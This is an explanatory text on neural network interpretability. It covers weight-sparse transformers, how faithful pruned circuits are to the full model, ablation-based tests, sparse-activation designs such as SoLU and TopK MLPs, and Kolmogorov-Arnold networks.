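| Change | Loss on ordinary code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
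| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

For a fixed total number of parameters, increasing a model's sparsity makes its circuits smaller but reduces its capability. The best available trade-offs between capability and circuit size form the capability-interpretability frontier. Making the model wider improves this frontier, so a larger model can have both a lower loss and smaller circuits.

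A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has more places to put them. For example, two nonzero weights can be placed in 6 ways among four positions and in 28 ways among eight. The wider model can represent anything the narrower one can by leaving the new positions empty, and it can also give more features their own channels. Each channel then has fewer connections on average, so circuits are easier to separate.

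Training still has to store and process the extra zeros, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones. The bottom row of the table shows that longer training made the models better at predicting code but generally made their circuits larger, and so harder to read.

Circuit size also doesn't measure how complicated each node is. A label such as "inside a nested list" is most useful if the node has only two values, on and off. The researchers tested whether two values are enough by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. Many circuits still worked, but some nodes need more. One node in the bracket circuit has three levels, for code outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

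Models with more nonzero weights generally worked better with two-valued nodes, although the results were noisy. This is the opposite of the pattern for circuit size. A sparser model may therefore have fewer connections to trace, but the exact values of its units may matter more, as they did in the black-wings example of leakage.

### Reading single weights

Circuits show what a weight does for one chosen task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a recognisable role across all the text a model handles. They set one MLP weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote short Python functions to identify where the weight matters. In one model trained on stories, a weight mattered mainly near words such as "called"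 and "shouted".

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only at positions where the function applies reduces the rise to 0.001, a recovery of 90%. Restoring it only at the other positions reduces the rise to 0.009, a recovery of 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function applies to no more than half of all positions, since a function that always applied would be useless.

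The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed, first on one new sample of text and then reliably across ten more samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Leo Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of reliably described weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had reliable descriptions.

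These descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, which is a fairly modest standard. Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the Python model failed the stricter test. Some of them may serve several functions, or one that is hard to describe briefly. Others affect the loss too little for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim to measure the effect reliably.

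## Testing whether extracted circuits match the model

Researchers make a pruned circuit by switching off most of the nodes in the original model. The result is a second, smaller model, which may do the task in a way the original doesn't, even if its loss on the task is low.

Suppose two nodes affect the score of the word "is". After a male name, node A adds 5 to the score and node B subtracts 5. At all other positions, both contribute 0. In the full model they cancel, so male names have no effect on "is". If the extracted circuit keeps A but switches B off, it strongly predicts "is" after every male name. The circuit then contains a path from male names to "is" that uses only the model's real weights but produces a behaviour the full model doesn't have.

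Mean ablation doesn't prevent this. If male names appear at 2% of positions, B's average is −0.1, so replacing B with its average still leaves "is" with 4.9 extra points.

Such combinations may be rare, but pruning searches for whichever set of nodes gives the lowest loss, and even 20 nodes can be switched on and off in more than a million ways. In earlier work on vision tasks, similar methods got good performance out of untrained networks with random weights.

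### A replication on simple stories

Jacob Drori cites that work in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong from February 2026. It describes a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which tested whether pruning misdescribes weight-sparse transformers. Drori trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers and between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights, on simple English stories. There were three tasks:

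- After "when leo ran to the beach," predict "he" or "she".
- After "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", predict "him" or "her", matching the first name.
- At the end of a sentence, predict a question mark or a full stop.

The sparse models again had smaller circuits, though on the punctuation task only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. Many of the circuits also looked sensible. One detected questions by word order, with a node that was positive after "do you" and negative after "you do".

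Drori then changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, the correct word after "when rita went to the woods," was "when". A model would not learn this pattern from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted the correct word from the whole vocabulary more than 95% of the time.

The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, so the nonsense task was harder, which Drori found somewhat reassuring. The nonsense task's circuit probably also used some of the model's real computation, since the model does have to distinguish male from female names. But pruning must have created most of the link from the name to "is" or "when". The nonsense task is the same kind of control as giving a concept bottleneck random strings for concepts, and the result suggests that a 30-node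 circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the model performs the task at all.

### Nodes that change their role

One circuit for the ordinary pronoun task uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in the pruned model it attends to every token equally because pruning removed all of its query and key nodes.

The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. If the name has a value of 7 and the other six tokens have values of 0, averaging all seven equally gives 1, all of it from the name. In the full model, the head's other value nodes respond to other words too, so the head has to use attention to pick out the name. The circuit leaves out that step, arguably the most interesting part of the mechanism.

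Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning.

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, him/her task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1, him/her task | Sign at the last token gives the first name's gender | Value at the last token doesn't depend on the first name |
| Layer 1, punctuation task | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Value at the last token doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question |

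The change in the first row is fairly mild. The node seems to have a higher value for male names than for female ones in both models, so pruning may just have shifted its baseline. The other two changes are more serious. For example, the label "detects questions" would be correct for the third node in the circuit but not in the model.

Ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact wouldn't necessarily expose these errors. Leo Gao and colleagues ran that test and found their models did much worse without the circuits. But removing a node that carries information about names will probably hurt performance on a pronoun task whether or not it plays the role attributed to it in the circuit. A circuit can therefore be necessary and sufficient for a task and still misdescribe how the model does it.

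### Different circuits from the same model

The him/her task could be used to test predictions on new prompts. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On these prompts, matching the first name's gender works as well as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when rita was at the house, mia hugged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

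The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones. It must have been mostly following the first rule, since the second is always wrong when the genders match.

Drori pruned this model 100 times on the same task and with the same settings, varying the random starting point and data order, and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they were following the wrong rule. Others did well on these prompts. The circuits' loss on the original prompts did not show which ones would fail.

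Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would eliminate this wrong rule. But a researcher has to think of the alternative first, and that could be difficult with less familiar behaviour.

### A shortcut through rescaling

Part of the problem may come from the model dividing the residual stream by its overall size before computing scores. Pruning makes that size smaller because fewer nodes write to the stream.

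Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 2, and the stream has a size of 10. Dividing the total by the size gives a contribution of 0.2. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes and the size falls to 1, their total of 0.2 is divided by 1, so the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all 20 did.

To block this shortcut, Drori recorded the sizes in the full model and used them in the pruned one. In the example, the two nodes would then contribute only 0.02. This made the circuits much larger at any given loss. On the him/her task, the change made circuits from a larger sparse model generalise better to same-gender prompts but those from a smaller one generalise worse, which surprised Drori. Each model had its own pruning settings, so lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference.

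### How far the critique reaches

These were two-layer models trained on children's-style stories, while most of the models that Leo Gao's team trained have eight layers. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas the original work set them to their mean activation, which is called mean ablation. Drori chose zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with it, even a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she" took about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite, that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. So it isn't clear how often the same failures would occur with the original procedure, although the example with A and B shows that they could.

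Drori doesn't report comparable tests on circuits from dense models, and those circuits may be just as unfaithful or more so. Drori presents the results as evidence against the pruning algorithm and says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising.

The finding that sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller depends on pruning. If pruning can assemble circuits that the full model doesn't use, some of the difference in size might reflect how easily pruning does this in each kind of model. Drori suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether the difference remains.

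Finding such a measure is hard. Drori ablated each node separately to find the 20 most important, then counted how many of them each circuit contained. Every circuit scored badly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs, in no recognisable pattern, and perhaps did little more than keep other activations in their normal range. An explanation of how a model chooses pronouns could reasonably leave them out.

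The bracket circuit from the previous section has better support than most. It correctly predicted that long lists would cause the unpruned model to make a particular mistake, and few circuits have been tested this way. A circuit that was merely a product of pruning would be unlikely to predict such a specific and odd error in the full model.

Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, can have the same weakness, although Drori expected them to be more faithful than pruned circuits. Researchers often build these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, separate networks that stand in for a trained model's MLPs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a toy model whose mechanism was known. The transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations, which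 matched the model's behaviour but hid the steps that produced it.

### What mean ablation leaves out

Leo Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits aren't fully faithful by a stricter standard, causal scrubbing. This method, described in *Causal Scrubbing* by the AI safety group Redwood Research, replaces a node's activation with one recorded on another input rather than with zero or an average.

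Suppose a node is +3 on half of all inputs and −3 on the other half. Its average is 0, so mean ablation sets it to 0. Resampling instead inserts +3 or −3 at random, so a circuit that works only when the node is 0 will fail. In early experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues found the resampling condition much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

Causal scrubbing also requires that any two values with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable. If a node supposedly encodes only whether the code is inside a string, swapping its value at one position inside a string for its value at another shouldn't affect the model's behavior. The extracted circuits met this condition on some tasks but not others.

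They defend mean ablation by arguing that unfamiliar activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. This argument would be reasonable if researchers chose the ablated nodes at random. But pruning chooses them to reduce the loss, so it can select the rare combinations that help. Drori's nonsense task shows that such combinations exist, at least with zero ablation.

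They also rejected activation patching, another common test, which swaps in activations from a paired prompt. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching therefore never changes the name and would miss the part of the circuit that copies it. Patching gave better scores than mean ablation but less satisfactory circuits.

Resampling can miss errors too. It wouldn't catch the example with A and B, because B is 0 at 98% of positions, so a value from another input would usually leave A's 5 points in place. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that cancellation can prevent the method from rejecting false hypotheses. A commenter there objects to comparing models by their average loss and would compare their outputs directly. If a model is right on 90% of one kind of prompt and 50% of another, and its circuit does the reverse, their averages are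 identical.

### Random and adversarial ablations

Another commenter on Drori's post had seen similar problems in a different method and proposed a stricter test. Pruning usually switches off every node outside the circuit at once. The commenter suggested switching off random subsets of those nodes instead, or using an optimiser to find the subset that raises the loss most.

This would catch the example with A and B. If the circuit contains A but not B, the optimiser can leave B on, which restores the cancellation and removes the 5 points from "is". More generally, the optimiser can leave every node on, which gives the full model, so no circuit can pass on a task that the full model fails. The nonsense circuit would therefore fail too. The test should also make it unnecessary to fix the sizes used in the rescaling step.

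If the optimiser could choose a different subset for every prompt, it might exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. The commenter's team therefore makes it choose one scheme for a whole batch of prompts.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used adversarial ablation on a four-layer dense language model with 67 million weights. Their method divides each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. For every piece, a second network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. The method then multiplies the piece by a number m, where

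g ≤ m ≤ 1

Each piece can take any strength from its value of g up to 1, so a piece with g = 1 has to stay fully on and one with g = 0 can be turned off completely. The output should stay almost the same for every permitted combination of strengths. Checking them all is impossible, since even 100 pieces that can only be on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations. Training therefore uses random combinations, along with ones that an optimiser has chosen to change the output the most.

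After a male name, removing A and B together doesn't change the output, but removing only one changes it by 5. Both would appear unimportant in a test that removes them together, but Braun and colleagues would count both as important. Their explanations may therefore be longer, because they have to include parts that cancel each other out.

This work shows that adversarial tests are practical on a language model much larger than Drori's. It interprets a dense model post hoc, though, so it doesn't show how well the circuits in sparse models would do on such tests.

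### Testing weights without choosing a task

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test single weights by removing one from an otherwise intact model, which avoids the risk of creating a new behaviour by pruning thousands of nodes. By their stricter measure, at most 15% of a sparse model's nonzero weights had a reliable description, still far more than in the dense models.

A vague description is unlikely to pass by luck. If a description applies to a random 40% of positions, restoring the weight there recovers about 40% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers about 60%. The score is the smaller of 0.4 and 1 − 0.6, so it is about 0.4. Descriptions can't apply to more than half of all positions, so a random one scores at most about 0.5, below the pass mark of 0.75.

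The larger risk is overfitting, because the method keeps the best of 100 candidate descriptions for each weight. The researchers therefore tested the chosen descriptions on ten new samples of text. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample. In Pythia-70m, the dense model trained on general text, only 47% did, so about half of the variation between its weights' scores was noise.

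The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. This is closer to the rates on a single new sample than to the strict rates but matches neither exactly, so it shouldn't be read as the share of weights with reliable descriptions. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the single-sample rates, 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones.

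The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. They differed by up to about 30 percentage points among the four language models tested, twice the best strict rate. The sparse models scored higher with all four, so the comparison is much more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

Most of the successful descriptions are simple, such as "the current token is a digit". Few refer to more than two or three neighbouring tokens, but wider context is sometimes essential. One weight in the string-closing circuit helps stop the model from closing a string too early. Its best description scored −0.98 when it could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when descriptions could refer to the previous eight tokens. Some of the weights without a successful description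 may therefore have a clear role that the permitted descriptions can't express.

Single weights can also reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron omits. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 incoming weights. Six raise its activation on verbs of speech, three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. Not all of these descriptions passed when tested individually, and the other 66 weights had effects too small to measure.

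Like other ablations, removing one weight at a time can miss weights that duplicate each other's function. It also doesn't show how the weights combine to produce an answer, which a circuit is supposed to explain.

### What sparse weights guarantee

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation if the zero weights are included. This is true but not very informative, because in a model with 1% of its weights nonzero, 99% would count as explained before anyone had looked at it.

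The zeros are still useful because they rule out most connections without pruning or ablation. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says the main advantage of weight sparsity is that it is a straightforward way to be sure that interactions are sparse. The paper also says sparse weights rule out interference weights, which are connections that exist only because features share neurons.

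The connections are not in doubt, and there is fairly good evidence that individual weights are easier to describe in sparse models than in dense ones. The evidence about whole circuits is much weaker. A few circuits have passed tests on the unpruned model, but the 16-fold difference in size comes from a procedure that can produce circuits the model doesn't use. Repeating the comparison with adversarial ablations would show how much of the difference is real, though the circuits would probably be larger in both kinds of model.

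## The cost of sparse weights and the alternative of sparse activations

Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models, even though as few as 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Leo Gao and colleagues attribute this inefficiency to chip design and the training method, and they expect better engineering to remove only part of it.

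### Why the zeros are expensive

Modern AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A block can measure 128 by 256, or 32,768 entries. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and these weights are scattered at random, a block contains about 33 of them. Almost no block is empty, so the chip can skip almost none, and nearly all of its multiplications are by zero.

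A program can instead multiply only the nonzero weights, using the slower part of the chip. Judging by arithmetic speed alone, this should save time once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Leo Gao's team found that it saved time only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. Chips can also exploit a regular pattern with at least two zeros in every four weights, but this at most doubles the speed. Even chips specialised for sparse weights wouldn't match the speed of dense designs, because the wiring that connects any input to any output takes up space that dense designs use for arithmetic.

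Training is also inefficient. Any zero weight can become nonzero again, so the method must compute updates for every weight. It also uses Adam, a standard training algorithm that stores two running averages per weight. If 1 million of a model's 1 billion weights are nonzero, Adam stores 2 billion averages, but only 2 million are for nonzero weights. When the researchers tried keeping only the most important averages, training worked less well. The models also start out dense, so software that skips zeros would save little early in training.

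Many neurons also die during training, meaning they stop contributing to the output. Keeping at least four connections per neuron reduces this risk, but it made predictions worse, and the researchers aren't sure they would do it again.

### How large sparse models can get

Leo Gao and colleagues say it is still hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. For comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 124 million weights. They consider it infeasible to use this method to train an interpretable frontier model (one as capable as the best available) or to fully explain an existing one. They aim instead for a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, from 2020.

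More computing power might not be enough. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, so people may need automated tools to make sense of them. Capable models may also do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Leaving some layers dense may help performance a little. Jacob Drori's story models have a dense output layer, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that this loses less performance than making the whole model sparse.

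### Bridges to a dense model

Because dense models need so much less compute, Leo Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside bridges between the two models, one before each attention module and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations at that point into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

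The training loss penalises inaccurate conversions. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of mixed models, whose computation starts in one network, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. Two four-layer models with eight modules each can be combined in 2⁸ = 256 ways, but training uses only combinations with a single crossing.

The researchers then tested whether changing one readable channel in the sparse model would produce a matching change in the dense model. They returned to the string-closing task and chose a channel that distinguishes double quotes from single ones. Suppose the channel is +2 for a double quote and −2 for a single quote, and the decoder maps each unit to (0.5, −0.1) in the dense model. Going from double to single changes the channel by −4, so the researchers would add −4 × (0.5, −0.1) = (−2, 0.4) to the dense model's activations.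 In the actual experiment, the prompt contained a double quote, and this kind of change steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

Their other experiment used the fact that `while True` needs a colon after it and `return True` needs a new line. They found a sparse channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. They gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and added the change that corresponds to `while True`. This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than with the quotes.

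Both results suggest that the sparse channels correspond to directions the dense model uses. They don't show that the dense model computes those directions through the same steps, and an ordinary probe might have found directions that steer it equally well. The researchers call the work preliminary. They also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens. The overlap is about as large as that between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is consistent with shared mechanisms, although some tokens are probably hard for any model.

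Bridges don't reduce the compute needed for sparse training, since someone still has to train the sparse model. Leo Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged model on only a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

### Splitting trained weights into sparse factors

It may be possible to avoid training a separate sparse model altogether. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a trained weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

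W ≈ A × B

A connects the inputs to a new set of units, and B connects these units to the outputs. Suppose a matrix connects 100 inputs to 100 outputs, and all 10,000 weights are 1. A single unit that adds up the 100 inputs and sends the total to every output produces the same outputs with 200 weights. Real matrices are less regular, so the product of A and B only approximates them. The method chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of text as closely as possible.

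Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2, which cut the number of nonzero weights in them by about 68%, to 26.8 million. They then retrained only those weights. For comparison, they trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights.

| Model | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposed GPT-2, retrained | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
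| Weight-sparse model from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The retrained model matched the one trained from scratch while using less than 1% as much text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2. It is much less sparse than the models in which 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, since it keeps about a third of the original number of nonzero weights. The comparison model left out the activation sparsity that Leo Gao's team used, so it may not show their method at its best.

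On two of four tasks, circuits from the decomposed model and the weight-sparse model needed similar numbers of connections. On the other two, ablating the weight-sparse model's circuits barely hurt performance or even improved it, while ablating the decomposed model's circuits did hurt performance. All of these circuits come from mean ablation, so they may misdescribe the full model in the same way as other pruned circuits.

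The retrained network has to use its sparse factors, so in that sense it is interpretable by construction, but it is no longer exactly GPT-2. Its new units also don't necessarily have clear meanings. Yan and colleagues looked at six highly ranked units in a circuit for greater-than comparisons, and four seemed related to numbers, quantities or measurements. They caution against assuming that every unit is independent or stands for one thing. The largest model they tested was Qwen3.5-27B, in which they replaced only one matrix.

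Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse throughout OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Their method puts an on-off gate on every possible connection between two tokens. Further training closes as many gates as possible while holding the loss near a chosen target. Only 0.44% of the connections stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for individual tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. Because the weights stay dense and the open connections differ from one input to the next, this is closer to activation sparsity than to weight sparsity.

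### Softmax Linear Units

Anthropic tried an early form of activation sparsity in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, kept the weights dense but changed the function that each MLP applies to its neurons:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the values into shares that add up to 1, as it does with the match scores in an attention head. Multiplying each value by its share turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. Training therefore favors putting each feature in its own neuron.

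In blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible explanation for 60% of the neurons, up from 35%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. At first, the SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a step after SoLU to rescale the activations removed this penalty, but probably partly by allowing superposition to return. Rescaling can enlarge a weak, spread-out pattern that SoLU has shrunk, so later layers can still use it. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding others, which become even harder to interpret.

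### Keeping only the largest activations

A stricter design sets most activations to exactly zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use this formula for each MLP:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in and V_out are dense weight matrices. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so at most K neurons affect the output. Dense matrices suit existing chips, but the model must still compute every neuron's activation to find the largest ones.

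The researchers trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories. Each layer has 256 × M neurons, where M ranges from 1 to 64. At most K neurons in each layer can be active on any one token, where K is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Their main model has M = 32 and K = 8, so 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active on any one token.

To measure how easily the neurons can be explained, GPT-4o-mini described each one from the texts that activated it most. It then used only the description to judge which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Half of the examples did, so guessing would score 0.5.

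| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Main sparse model | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Each score is an average over 100 neurons, with an uncertainty of about ±0.05. The dense model of the same width scores only slightly better than the narrower one, so most of the gain comes from sparsity. But the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss. The test also favoured examples with strong activations, so it is less informative about weak activations, which might have other meanings.

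A model with readable neurons is also useful for testing post-hoc methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, and set each to use the layer's number of neurons and the number active at once. They measured how closely the learned features matched the neurons' true output weights, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The transcoder averaged 0.71 and the sparse autoencoder 0.46. The autoencoder did poorly even though the layer's output is a sum of a few features, as the method assumes.

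### Circuits for single predictions

The main sparse model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98% after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven neurons preserve about 96% of that probability when all other MLP neurons are set to zero. Setting only those eleven to zero leaves 20% of it. The researchers repeated the search for such a circuit on 15 more prompts. The median prompt needed 12 neurons to preserve at least 95% of the original probability, but one needed 49 and another fell short even with 50.

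The circuits did less well in tests where the researchers removed them from the full model. Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them still leaves "mirror" with 90% of its original probability, so other neurons must also be able to predict it.

The count of twelve neurons isn't comparable with the hundreds of edges in an average weight-sparse circuit. The neuron circuits each explain one prediction, whereas Leo Gao's weight-sparse circuits each have to work for a whole task. The neuron count also leaves out attention and the dense connections between neurons. Like pruning, the search for neurons could also find combinations that the full model doesn't rely on.

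### Trading width for sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models:

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

For M = 32 and K = 8, the formula gives 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969 = 1.44, compared with a measured loss of 1.466. The error of about 0.025 is small relative to the total loss, but it is more than half of the 0.044 reduction that the formula predicts from raising K from 8 to 64 at this width.

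Because the exponent for M is larger, a fairly modest increase in width can make up for fewer active neurons. Going from K = 64 to K = 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layers 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 times as wide cancels that increase. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a possible route to larger interpretable models. They note that mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLPs 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in compute, although the units in those models remain polysemantic.

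Increasing width has diminishing returns, partly because of dead neurons. The method restarts inactive neurons every 1,000 training steps, yet 3.5% of neurons were dead in the main model and 22.9% in the model with M = 64 and K = 8.

This is very weak evidence about large language models. The 35 models have the same depth and were trained on the same stories with the same random seed, and the formula has no term for the number of layers or the amount of training text. In the main model, only 40 MLP neurons are active on each token across all five layers. That may be enough for a simple story, but Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning, world knowledge and long-range dependencies are beyond models of this size. A model that could handle them might need far more active neurons per token, and those neurons might be much harder to describe.

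## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Sparse designs give people fewer parts to trace, while a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) replaces each weight with a learned curve that people can plot and may recognise, for example as a sine wave. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design for small problems in science. A revised and more cautious version (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR.

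### The theorem

In the 1950s, the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that curves of one variable and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. For n inputs, the formula is

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_q,p(x_p) )

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. Each inner curve φ takes one input. The formula adds up n of these results, passes the sum through an outer curve Φ, and adds up the 2n + 1 outer results. A function of two inputs therefore needs at most 10 inner curves and 5 outer ones. *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that this representation is exact and not an approximation.

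Some functions need far fewer curves. For positive x and y, xy = exp(log x + log y), which uses two inner curves and one outer curve.

The curves in the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem can be jagged or even fractal, so a network may never learn them in training. Liu and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem by adding more layers and relying on the fact that many functions in science are built from a few smooth steps.

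### Curves on the edges

Each connection, or edge, in a KAN has its own edge function, and each node adds up the results that reach it. The value of node j in the next layer is

φ_j,1(x₁) + φ_j,2(x₂) + … + φ_j,n(xₙ)

A list of layer sizes gives the network's shape. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five middle nodes and one output, so it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 edges. The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem uses this shape for functions of two inputs.

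A KAN with a single layer and one output is a generalized additive model, like the one for wheat yields, so it can't represent an interaction between inputs. Adding a second layer makes this possible. Let the season be 0 for dry and 1 for wet, and the fertiliser 0 for none and 1 for a full dose. One middle node adds the two numbers, and its outgoing curve is 0 at totals of 0 and 1 but rises to 2 at a total of 2. Another node carries only the season, and its outgoing curve is 2 for dry and 3 for wet. The output adds the values of the two curves, giving 3 + 2 = 5 tonnes for a fertilised wet field and 2 + 0 = 2 tonnes for a fertilised dry one. It also matches the yields of the two unfertilised fields exactly.

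Liu and colleagues know of no version of the theorem for deeper networks, but depth seems to help in practice. In the ICLR version of their paper, they fitted a function of four variables that applies squares, then sines, then an exponential. A three-layer KAN learned smooth curves for it, while a two-layer KAN had a higher error and learned some curves that oscillated wildly.

### What a curve costs

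Each edge function has a fixed smooth part and a spline:

φ(x) = w_b × b(x) + w_s × spline(x)

The fixed part, b(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), is close to 0 for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. Training adjusts the two multipliers, w_b and w_s, and the shape of the spline.

A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. A spline with five intervals and a cubic piece, a + bx + cx² + dx³, on each has 20 coefficients. At each of the four joins, the two pieces must agree in height, slope and curvature, which imposes 12 conditions and leaves 8 free parameters. In general, a spline with G intervals and pieces of degree k has G + k free parameters.

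The software stores these eight numbers as the heights of eight overlapping bumps. Each bump covers at most four intervals, so changing one number reshapes only that part of the curve. With the two multipliers, the edge has ten trainable numbers, compared with one weight per edge in an ordinary network.

An ordinary network has 10,000 weights between two layers of 100 nodes, while a KAN has 80,000 spline coefficients. KANs can use fewer parameters only if they need far fewer nodes, and Liu and colleagues report that they usually do.

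Researchers can refine a KAN's curves without restarting training, by fitting a spline with more intervals to each existing curve and then continuing to train. In one test with 1,000 training points, they refined a [2, 5, 1] KAN from 3 intervals per curve to 1,000. The error on new data was lowest at about 50 intervals and then rose, because the curves began to fit chance features of the training sample.

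### From network to formula

The curves can already be read as plots. To get a formula, Liu and colleagues train the network to use few edges, remove the unused nodes, replace the remaining curves with known functions and retrain.

The first step adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × (total size of the edges + entropy)

An edge's size is the average absolute value of its output on the training data. Entropy measures how evenly the total size is spread over the edges. Two edges of size 1 have a total of 2 and an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. One edge of size 2 and another of size 0 have the same total but an entropy of 0. A penalty on the total alone would be the same for both pairs, and Liu and colleagues found many duplicate curves when they left out the entropy term.

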